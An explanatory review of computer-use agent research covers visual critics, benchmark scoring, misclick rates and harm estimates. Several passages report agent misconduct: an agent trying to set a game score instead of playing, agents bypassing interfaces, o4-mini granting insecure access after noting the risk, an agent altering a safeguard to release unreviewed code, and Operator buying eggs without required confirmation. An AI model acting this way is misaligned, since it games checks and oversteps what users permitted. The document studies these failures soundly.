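Another option is to turn each change into text, so the agent doesn't have to keep comparing old screenshots. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, June 2026) does this with a critic, a second model that reviews the agent's work.

The critic acts twice in each step. It first receives the screenshots from before and after the last action and a running summary of the task. It reports what changed, or that nothing did, and updates the summary for the agent. After the agent proposes its next action, the critic receives the current screenshot with a red X at the proposed click position. It identifies the element under the X, predicts what the click will do, and either approves the action or explains what is wrong, in which case the agent tries again.

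Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B as the critic on 52,000 examples based on recorded runs. 20,000 taught it to update the summary, and 32,000 taught it to judge actions, half of which were correct and half deliberately made wrong. A larger Qwen model wrote the explanations. In 30% of the examples for judging actions, they hid the agent's stated intention so that the critic couldn't approve a click described as "click on the Sales menu" without looking at what was under the X.

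The critic improved average success across web, phone and Windows tasks from 31.0% to 38.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 41.4% to 50.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also tested the critic's two functions separately on the web tasks. The counts are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Web tasks completed, out of 154 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 20 | 47 |
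| Click check only | 33 | 54 |
| Running summary only | 36 | 66 |
| Both | 39 | 70 |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 19 more tasks with the summary but only 7 more with the click check. Adding the click check to the summary gained three or four tasks with either model, too few to be sure the improvement is real, because each result comes from a single run.

In one example, an agent tried to open a map's route planner, but its click had no effect. A critic without a record of earlier changes approved the click, and the agent repeated it. With the summary, the agent could see that its first attempt had failed and try something else.

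Asking a model to compare the screens may matter more than training it to do so. When an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the summary and a trained critic checked the clicks, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 38 tasks, one fewer than with the fully trained critic. These results don't show how often the summaries are correct. If the critic writes that invoice 4471 has disappeared when it has only moved, the agent will carry that mistake into every later step.

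### Clicking on a screen that no longer exists

Careful comparison takes time, and the screen can change in the meantime. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average delay of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. Extra checks lengthen this delay. In Lee and colleagues' web tests, the full critic raised the average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds, and both of its reviews happen after the program captures the current screen.

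In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a web page changes during this delay. They ran ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In some cases the layout changed, such as when a late advertisement pushed an item aside or a carousel moved on. In others, information changed or expired. An agent told to buy a ticket for at most $600 might see a price of $500 that rises to $700 before it clicks.

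Seven of the agents failed in all 14 cases. They click at screen coordinates, so after a layout change they hit whatever has moved into that position. The other three select elements through the page's code, so their clicks reach the chosen element even if it has moved, and they avoided all five layout errors. But they failed in all nine cases where information changed or expired, because clicking the right button can still complete a purchase at the wrong price.

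These results show that better vision alone can't prevent such errors, because an agent can't see a change that happens after its last screenshot. Warning one of the agents in its instructions that pages may change made no measurable difference. A program that monitored the page and stopped the action if anything relevant had changed prevented the errors in all 14 cases. The results don't show how often agents make such errors in normal use, because the researchers chose pages that change and controlled when the constructed pages changed.

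For the two invoice deletions, the delay depends on whether the agent takes a new screenshot after the first. If it does, and finds invoice 4471 by its number, the list has only a few seconds to change before the second click. If it sends both clicks in one batch, the second lands on Osei Catering's invoice.

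## How much of agents' failure on whole tasks is visual?

Wrong clicks account for few of the failures on whole tasks, but mistakes in judging the screen may account for many more. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced 9 of 122 genuine failures to a click in the wrong place or on the wrong control. In 36 others, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. In some of these cases the agent may have been unable to see that nothing had changed, and in others it may not have checked.

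### Is computer use already solved?

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the world's best at computer use and says it can do many time-consuming tasks faster than the user can. Scores on short tasks support the view that computer use is largely solved. OSWorld-Verified, the corrected first version of OSWorld, consists mostly of tasks that take a person a few minutes. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of them and the best system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026. People completed about 72% of the original, uncorrected tasks.

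*Computer use is far from solved*, a July 2026 essay by Steelman Labs, argues the opposite. Steelman Labs has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it is developing a different type of agent, but the essay's main figure is accurate. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent at the time, completed only 20.6% of the new version's tasks. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

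The 20.6% is now out of date. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The newest figures come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November, and use a later version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1. The table also includes a score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon from Steel.dev's leaderboard, which collects published results. "Offline" means the subset of tasks that work without internet access.

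| Test | What the score counts | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Completed tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Completed tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Completed tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Partial credit | Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline | Partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline | Partial credit | Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% |
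| OSWorld 2.1, offline | Partial credit | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline | Partial credit | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline | Partial credit | Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline | Partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Anthropic's table doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra. Snorkel lists that model first on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, another test of long professional tasks, with a pass rate of 47.5%, just ahead of Fable 5.2 at 46.9%.

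### Why the numbers are so far apart

Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer than in the first version. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial in a PDF, find the right amount on messy receipts, and trace the order through emails and a bank account. It also has to look up employee details in an old report, respond to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. An agent that does all this but enters one wrong amount has not completed the task.

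Partial credit rewards the steps that did work. If an agent completes a share c of the tasks and earns average credit u on the rest, its partial score is

c + (1 − c)u.

Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks and had a partial-credit score of 77.7%, so it earned about 60% of the available credit on the tasks it failed (0.777 ≈ 0.443 + 0.557 × 0.60). For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's product page gives only a partial-credit score, 89.3%. If that model also earned 60% of the credit on its unfinished tasks, it completed about 73% of the tasks, but if it earned 80%, it completed only about 47%. We therefore can't tell from the 89.3% alone whether computer use is solved.

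Scores also depend on the benchmark version, the subset of tasks and the grading. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% in OpenAI's table and 79.5% in Anthropic's, which uses the later version. Snorkel lists two runs of Opus 5 at maximum effort, one completing 31.4% of tasks and the other 44.3%, and doesn't explain the difference. Vellum, an AI software company, reports 39.6% for the same model, a figure from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1. OpenAI notes that Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for that launch.

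Agents can evidently do most short desktop jobs, but they still often leave something missing or wrong in long ones. Steelman Labs also calls larger models and more computation a dead end, but later results fit that claim less well. Even the lower figure for Opus 5 is about one and a half times the 20.6% the essay cites, although changes to the benchmark may explain part of the rise.

### Failures that were the benchmark's fault

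Dong and colleagues examined 150 public recordings of tasks that benchmarks had marked as failed, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots in every recording. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 recordings on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of these cases, the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected the result. In the other 7, the task was impossible. For example, one OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and in one web task the agent got a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. The error rate was 10 out of 57 on OSWorld-Verified and 0 out of 24 on WorkArena, a test of office software.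 Another 5 recordings didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

We can't just add the wrongly rejected tasks to an agent's score, because the researchers didn't check the recorded successes, and some of those are probably wrong too. In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI describes a task in which the user asks the agent to zoom out a little from 260%. The checking program accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%.

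As agents improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures. XLANG Lab had collected about 300 reported problems with OSWorld before it released the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. Even after that release, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, and Fable 5 fails only 14%. The lab may have since fixed some of those errors, and some help agents rather than hurt them. But broken tasks could explain why scores have levelled off. In system-card figures from June collected by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos Preview scored 85.4% and the later Fable 5 scored 85.0%. OSWorld-Verified may therefore have few failures left that are the agent's fault, visual or otherwise.

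### What went wrong in the genuine failures

For each of the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that made the task fail.

| Earliest decisive mistake | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 | 29.5% |
| Kept returning to a plan that didn't work | 20 | 16.4% |
| Violated the instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
| Clicked the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
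| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 6 | 4.9% |
| Planned around a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Checked the result wrongly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| Lost track of earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

The paper groups repeated actions, early stops and bad checks as verification failures, which make up 39.3% of the total. Planning failures make up 35.2%, and execution failures, which include wrong clicks, make up only 13.9%.

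These shares are rough because the two models often gave different causes (kappa was 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The agents are also fairly old, since the 93 web recordings come from a collection published in 2025.

Newer agents show a similar pattern. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper, which covers models up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, concludes that agents perform individual actions well but forget constraints, miss information that arrives partway through a task, and guess instead of asking the user. They devote less than 7% of their effort to finding and repairing their own mistakes.

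Steelman Labs draws a different conclusion from the same paper, which shows that agents devote most of their actions to looking at the screen and operating it. The company sees this as a sign that seeing and clicking are the bottleneck. But an agent that works through a screen has to look and click at almost every step, even if it rarely makes a mistake, so its failures may have other causes.

According to OpenAI's figures, the miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two-thirds from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, from 23.1% to 7.3%, while the credit lost on OSWorld 2.0 fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. If missed targets were the main cause of failure, the credit lost should have fallen further. This is weak evidence, because ScreenSpot-Pro uses unusually small targets and GPT-5.6 Sol may already have hit ordinary buttons nearly every time.

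### When is a failed check a visual mistake?

Dong and colleagues classify repetition by its cause. If the agent can't think of another approach, they call it a planning failure. If it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its last action had no effect, they call it a verification failure. The second label doesn't explain why the agent didn't notice.

In one WorkArena task, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The message is plain text, so poor vision is an unlikely explanation. The agent may never have compared the new screenshot with the old one, or it may have noticed that nothing had changed and assumed the page was slow. Poor vision would be a more plausible explanation if the agent had been clicking a tiny checkbox and couldn't see whether the click had worked.

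A repeated action can also hide a wrong click. Suppose an agent misses a small button by a few pixels, then clicks the same spot again. Under the paper's rule, this should count as a clicking error because the miss was the original mistake. But a reviewer watching the recording may think the agent keeps hitting the button to no effect.

Visual mistakes would account for 9 of the 122 failures (7%) if none of the 36 repetitions and 4 bad checks were visual, and 49 (40%) if all of them were. The share could be even higher, since an agent that plans around a feature that doesn't exist may have misread an icon. The desktop study by Ma and colleagues suggests that the visual share can be large, because most of the failures it attributed to wrong checks began with a misidentified change. However, that agent compared the screens after every action, so the study provides little evidence about agents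 that don't.

Two experiments on the same failed runs could answer much of this question. In the first, researchers would stop the run when the agent starts repeating an action, show the same model only the screenshots from before and after that action, and ask what changed. A wrong answer would suggest a visual failure. If the model answers correctly, it can make the comparison but either didn't make it during the task or didn't act on it.

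In the second experiment, a program would add one sentence to the agent's input, saying that the last action had not changed the screen, and let the run continue. If the agent then tried something else, it had lacked that information. If it clicked the same button again, the problem would be in its planning. This experiment can't show whether an agent that lacked the information had checked the screen and failed to recognize that it was unchanged, or hadn't checked at all, so the first experiment is also necessary.

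Suitable cases should be easy to find. Dong and colleagues suggest scanning recordings for repeated actions with no change between consecutive screenshots, which doesn't require a model. They haven't checked how accurate such a scan would be, and slow-loading pages would cause false alarms.

No published study seems to have run both experiments. In the closest one, by Lee and colleagues, agents finished more web tasks when a critic described each change in writing. This may be because agents often lack information about what changed, but the written summary also reminded them of their earlier progress, which could explain some of the improvement.

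### Getting the job done without the screen

Agents can also avoid visual judgements. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks require only a terminal (a window for typing commands). In a further 30%, scripts can replace much of the clicking. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would have to find the blank cells by eye, but an agent can fill them with a short Python script, without locating anything on the screen.

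Agents also bypass the interface in OSWorld 2.0, according to Steelman Labs. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address the page sends bookings to, and sent the reservation there itself. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket in a similar way. Asked to combine two images in the image editor GIMP, GPT-5.5 wrote a Python script. In a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 instead of playing. The company says that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks but gives no count.

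Some of these cases are more dubious than others. Making up a game score is cheating, but a user who wants a hotel room gets one whether or not the agent takes a shortcut. XLANG Lab's reviewers looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked, including through APIs (channels by which programs exchange data) and browser storage. They had no reason to rule out every shortcut that gives the user the right result.

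Fable 5's 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified is better evidence of skill with the screen, because the official table lists that run as having no accessibility tree and no separate tool for running code. But an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type a script. Epoch AI saw models without a code tool, such as Claude Sonnet 4, download packages for editing spreadsheets.

An agent that handled the invoice list through the page's code would not have to compare, align or track any rows by eye. Even if it succeeded, the firm would not know whether it could match a Delete icon to its row by sight.

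That matters if the firm later runs the same agent through a remote desktop that supplies only a picture. The agent would have to make the visual judgements it had been avoiding, and its earlier success rate would be a poor guide to how well it would do. Shortcuts can also weaken supervision. Steelman Labs warns of unexpected side effects when agents use software in ways its designers didn't intend. For example, a deletion request sent straight to the server may skip the "Are you sure?" dialog that would have let the clerk stop it.

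## How often do agents misclick, and when does it do harm?

Nobody seems to have published a rate of harmful misclicks for agents in ordinary use. On tests of single clicks, small open models miss from a sixth to more than half of their targets, and most of those misses hit another element instead of empty background. Such a click does lasting harm only if the element triggers something irreversible and nothing stops it in time. It is unknown how often either condition is met.

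Miss rates vary too much between models and tests for one figure to describe all agents. GPT-6 Astra missed 7.3% of the tiny targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, while Claude Opus 5 missed 1.2% of 500 spreadsheet tasks. The newest models probably miss ordinary buttons much less than 7% of the time.

### Where missed clicks land

In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the wrong clicks made by ten open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Every model attempted the same 16,164 instructions from five datasets, which gave 161,640 predicted clicks in total. The datasets include ScreenSpot-Pro, UI-Vision and the easier MMBench-GUI L2, which covers several kinds of device.

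The researchers used a program called OmniParser to draw boxes around the text and icons in each screenshot. They counted a miss inside one of these boxes as a click on another element, and any other miss as a click on the background. For the median model, between 74.3% and 88.8% of misses hit another element, depending on the dataset, compared with 22.7% to 39.3% for clicks at random positions. So when these models miss, they have usually picked the wrong element.

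The table shows five of the models. The shares are calculated from the paper's accuracy and error rates.

| Model | Missed, ScreenSpot-Pro | Share of misses on another element | Missed, MMBench-GUI L2 | Share of misses on another element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 44.7% | 79% | 16.1% | 92% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 45.2% | 85% | 20.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.3% | 75% | 16.3% | 90% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 50.4% | 66% | 24.6% | 84% |
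| GUI-Actor-7B | 55.9% | 78% | 30.4% | 64% |

A more accurate model can still hit more wrong elements. In 1,000 attempts at ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B would miss about 452 times and UI-TARS-1.5-7B about 504 times. But GUI-Libra-8B would hit a wrong element about 382 times, compared with about 330 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A developer who chose between the two on accuracy alone would pick the one that makes more of the clicks that can do damage.

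Different models often choose the same distractor. When at least two models got an instruction wrong, two or more of them clicked the same distractor in 55% to 79% of cases. When at least five got it wrong, five or more clicked the same one in 13% to 28% of cases. Something about these screens and instructions leads models with different training to make the same mistake, although many of the ten models descend from the same family of base models.

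The researchers checked their labels. Two annotators agreed with the program on 92 of 100 clicks it had labelled as misses. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 clicks on other elements and judged 94% to be real mistakes rather than bad annotations or equally valid choices.

A bigger problem is that OmniParser boxes any text or icon, including plain labels and paragraphs, and a click on a plain label usually does nothing. The share of misses that trigger something is therefore probably lower than 74% to 89%. But a click on the background can also do harm, such as closing a dialog or, in a drawing program, adding a mark to the picture. If the agent has sent a click and typing in one batch, the text may go into whichever field was active before the click.

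Most misses land some way from the target, but they are more densely clustered near it than elsewhere on the screen. Zhang and colleagues drew a rectangle around each target, three times its width and height, and counted the misses inside and outside. Far more fell outside, but the outside is most of the screen. There were at least 2.7 times as many misses per unit of area inside as outside, for every model and dataset and for all four rectangle sizes they tried.

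A click outside the rectangle can still be very close to the target. If the bin icons in the invoice list are 16 pixels tall and the rows 32, the rectangle reaches only 24 pixels above and below the centre of an icon, so a click on the centre of the next row's bin, 32 pixels away, would count as far from the target.

### Clicks outside both candidates

These results don't necessarily conflict with *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, in which 60% to 92% of clicks landed outside both marked candidates. That test marks only two elements per screenshot, and a real screen may contain a hundred. A click on any other element, including the landmark, counts as "outside both".

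Both findings can therefore be true of the same click. Asked for the icon to the right of "break debugger", a model might click a third icon two places along. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* would count this as a click on neither candidate, and the ConClick census would count it as a click on another element. Both studies used screenshots from UI-Vision, so many of the clicks outside both candidates probably hit another element. Someone could run OmniParser on the recorded clicks to find out how many.

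The census includes no frontier models. These miss less often, but when they do miss, they could be at least as likely to hit another element. When Zhang and colleagues combined a new training method with repeated looks at parts of the screen, Qwen3-VL-8B's misses on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by 39%, but its clicks on wrong elements fell by only 24%. About 94% of the remaining misses hit another element. If larger models improve the same way, their clicks on blank background will fall faster than their clicks on wrong elements.

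### An estimate of harmful misclicks

The expected number of harmful misclicks, H, is a product of five factors:

H = N × m × e × r × u

- N is the number of clicks.
- m is the miss rate.
- e is the share of misses that land on another element.
- r is the share of those that set off something irreversible.
- u is the share of those that nothing stops before they take effect.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks and misses 2% of them, 80% of the misses hit another element, 1% of those trigger something irreversible, and half of these go through. Then

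H = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.08,

or one harmful misclick in every 12,500 clicks. These figures are illustrative. Only the 0.8 has a measurement behind it, and that comes from small models. The 2% is a guess for a good model on ordinary screens, and the last two factors are placeholders.

r is the least certain factor. If it's 10% instead of 1%, H rises to 0.8. No study seems to have recorded what the wrongly clicked elements do. Annotators could start with the ConClick training data, which contains 4,292 pairs of a target and a distractor that two models wrongly chose, and label each distractor by what clicking it would do.

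At 0.08 accidents per thousand clicks, one clerk's agent would rarely have an accident, but a service whose agents make ten million clicks a day would have 800 a day.

The formula leaves out reversible mistakes that nobody notices. If an agent ticks the wrong box in a permissions table, an administrator can untick it, but only after noticing the mistake. In the example, about 16 clicks in 1,000 hit a wrong element, and almost all of them are reversible. If one in ten of these clicks alters saved data, and one in ten of those alterations goes unnoticed, that adds about 0.16 lasting errors per 1,000 clicks, twice as many as the irreversible ones.

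### What makes a click irreversible

Whether a click can be undone depends mostly on the software. Deleting an invoice is a minor matter if the program keeps deleted records in a bin for a month, but serious if it erases them at once. A sent email or a completed bank transfer is usually hard to take back.

In the position paper *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents suffer from "irreversibility blindness". An agent that doesn't classify actions by how easily it can undo them will click "Confirm Delete" as readily as "Next". They don't measure this, and their argument fits some newer models less well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains that model to take care over consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask the user first.

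Such training does little against misclicks, however, because the agent doesn't know it's about to do something harmful. If it means to click Edit but hits Delete, it has no reason to pause.

A confirmation dialog helps more in that case, because the agent expected an editing form and gets "Are you sure?" instead. But if the agent meant to delete invoice 4518 and clicked the bin in the Osei Catering row, which is invoice 4602, it expects a dialog and is ready to confirm. The dialog will then help only if it shows which invoice will be deleted and the agent reads it. Asking the clerk beforehand doesn't help, since the clerk would approve the deletion of 4518 and the agent would then delete 4602.

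### Why the factors aren't independent

Multiplying the five factors is valid if each share is measured among the clicks that remain after the previous step. Averages from elsewhere can be misleading. For example, if 1% of all elements in a program trigger irreversible actions, r may be higher than 1%, because misses tend to fall near the target or on things that resemble it, and designers often put Delete next to Edit, at the same size and in the same style.

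Another made-up case shows how large the error can be. An agent makes 900 of its 1,000 clicks on uncrowded pages, where it misses 1% of the time and no click is irreversible. It makes the other 100 in a crowded list, where it misses 11% of the time and 10% of the elements are Delete icons. The averages are the same as before, with 20 misses in 1,000 clicks and an irreversible share of 1%. However, only the 11 misses in the list can do harm.

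| Assumption | Misses that can do harm | On another element | On an irreversible element | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages multiplied together | 20 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Delete icons only in the crowded list | 11 | 8.8 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| The same, and half of the wrong elements hit in the list are Delete icons | 11 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

In the third row, the agent mostly aims for Edit icons that are next to Delete icons. Its expected harm is more than 27 times the first estimate, although its overall miss rate is the same.

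An agent that mistook one row for another when it clicked may make the same mistake when it checks the result. Using a second model to check may help less than expected, since different models often choose the same distractor.

Many programs require a dialog or a second step before their most destructive commands, so a single misclick often can't complete them. A developer therefore has to estimate the risk separately for each kind of screen, starting with those where a misclick would do harm.

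### Long tasks and recovery

A common shortcut is to raise the success rate of one click to the power of the number of clicks. An agent that hits 98% of its targets would then get through a task of 250 clicks with a probability of

0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

OSWorld 2.0 tasks take more than 250 steps on average, though not all of them are clicks, and Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks. If every mistake ruined the task, an agent would have to make fewer than one mistake of any kind in 300 steps to get that result. More likely, most mistakes don't ruin the task. For example, if the agent clicks beside a menu, the next screenshot shows that the menu is still closed, and the agent clicks again.

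If an agent recovers from a share q of its misses, its chance of getting through n clicks is roughly

(1 − m(1 − q))ⁿ.

If an agent misses 2% of its clicks but recovers from nine misses in ten, its chance of getting through 250 clicks without an unrecovered miss is 0.998²⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, about a hundred times the chance without recovery. Wang and colleagues use control theory to make a similar point, that errors accumulate unless a system uses the results of its actions to correct them. Real agents vary in how well they do this. In the failed runs that Dong and colleagues studied, the most common decisive mistake was to keep repeating an action that changed nothing.

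The shortcut also assumes that misses are spread evenly over tasks. At a miss rate of 2%, an agent misses five times on average in 250 clicks. But if all the misses occur in the one task in ten that involves tiny checkboxes, the other nine tasks have none.

For irreversible clicks, multiplying the chances that each click avoids harm gives a more accurate estimate, because the agent can't recover from a mistake. At 0.08 harmful misclicks per 1,000 clicks, the chance of at least one in a 250-click task is 1 − 0.99992²⁵⁰ ≈ 2%. The agent may still finish the task after a harmful misclick. For example, it could delete Osei Catering's invoice by accident, notice that the duplicate is still there and delete that as well. A program that checks only whether the duplicate is gone would then record a success.

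### Developers' tests of mistakes

One developer has counted harmful mistakes on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test that the company ran before it released its Operator agent in January 2025. The model attempted 100 tasks of the kind OpenAI expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, without any safeguards. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

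- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two tasks, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the rate of serious mistakes is wide, from about 2% to 11%. The model was also built on GPT-4o, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

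OpenAI doesn't give the causes of the five mistakes. All of them could have been visual, since an agent can pick the wrong name from a list of suggestions, tick the box that selects every email, or click the neighbouring day in a calendar. But an agent with perfect vision could make the same mistakes by misunderstanding the request or misremembering a date.

The company reports that having the agent ask the user for confirmation before it finalises an action reduced the risk by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the finished model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. Because the two figures are so close, the 90% figure may be based on the assumption that users catch nearly every mistake they are shown.

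OpenAI's later tests measure how often the model asks for confirmation. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it reran the confirmation test and reported that the model asked in 94% of cases, including every financial transaction (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, reports 91.0% for Operator's successor and notes that the true rate is higher because the test misses some confirmations. Neither document repeats the count of mistakes on 100 ordinary tasks.

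The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, comes closer to the original test because it counts bad outcomes. OpenAI had the model do computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace applications, with and without the policy on when to ask the user. The table shows how often the main kinds of harm occurred.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
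|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The tests behind Operator's 13% and Astra's 3% are too different for the fall to measure progress over those 20 months. Operator was tested on ordinary tasks, while Astra's were deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and similar-looking resources. Astra's rate on ordinary work may therefore be lower than 3%.

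The results don't separate visual errors from others. However, an instruction to ask first can stop only actions that an agent knows it's about to take, and the policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. Most of the outcomes it prevented therefore probably came from deliberate steps rather than stray clicks, though the agent might still have chosen the wrong file or recipient because it misread the screen.

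The 0.0% rate of destructive actions is encouraging for tasks like the clerk's, since deleting the wrong invoice would presumably count. But OpenAI doesn't state the number of tasks, so it's unclear how far above zero the true rate could be.

### Harm without a visual error

An agent can also do damage when every click lands where it should. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind goal-directedness" for the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their test for it, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on the OSWorld desktop, 30 for each of three patterns.

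In the first pattern, the request seems harmless until the agent looks at the material. For example, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes. In the second, the request is ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to run the script that tidies up a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and an agent that guesses from the file names can delete everything. In the third, the request contradicts itself or is impossible, such as a request to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

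A language model judged whether the agent in each run showed the intention to go ahead blindly, and whether it fully carried out the undesired action. On 48 runs that people also judged, it agreed with them 93.75% of the time. On average, the nine models showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. The table gives the results for seven of them. The last column covers runs in which the agent was instructed to stop and reflect before each step.

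| Model | Showed the intention | Carried it out | Showed the intention, told to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 45.6% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 73.3% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% |

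Poor visual perception can't be the main cause, because all the agents could read the accessibility tree. DeepSeek-R1 can't process images and worked from the tree alone, yet it had the highest rate of blind intentions and tied with o4-mini for the highest rate of carrying them out.

The two small vision models carried out few undesired actions because they lacked the ability, not because they were more cautious. Clicking more accurately would make such models more dangerous on these tasks, because they would complete more undesired actions.

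Sometimes the agent recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. In one run, o4-mini wrote that full access for everyone was insecure and that a stricter setting would be safer, but then typed the command for full access.

The rates don't measure how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's 3.4% on OpenAI's workplace tasks suggests that newer models are more careful, although nobody seems to have published its result on BLIND-ACT.

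Agents can also delete files without using the screen. A command such as "rm -rf" erases a whole folder, usually without a confirmation dialog or a recycle bin to restore it from. Wang and colleagues consider command-line agents more dangerous than clicking ones in this respect, although they get clearer feedback, since a command returns text and a code that shows whether it succeeded.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation to look for serious overreach, meaning actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Its monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra in 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135%). In one case, Astra changed a safeguard so that it could release code from an unreviewed branch. These are errors of judgement about what the user has permitted, so better vision wouldn't prevent them.

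### Has a misclick caused a known incident?

In one well-documented accident, OpenAI's computer-use agent Operator bought a dozen eggs for a user who had asked only for a price comparison. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that the agent spent $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguards required. OpenAI acknowledged the failure.

In the NZ Herald, the user describes the reason for the purchase as unclear. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip made up the rest. A single misclick is unlikely to explain the purchase, because the agent also added a tip and a priority fee and declined a membership offer. It more likely acted deliberately towards the wrong goal. A visual error may have contributed when Operator later reported the total as $19.68, as the user suspected that the checkout screen had obscured some of the fees.

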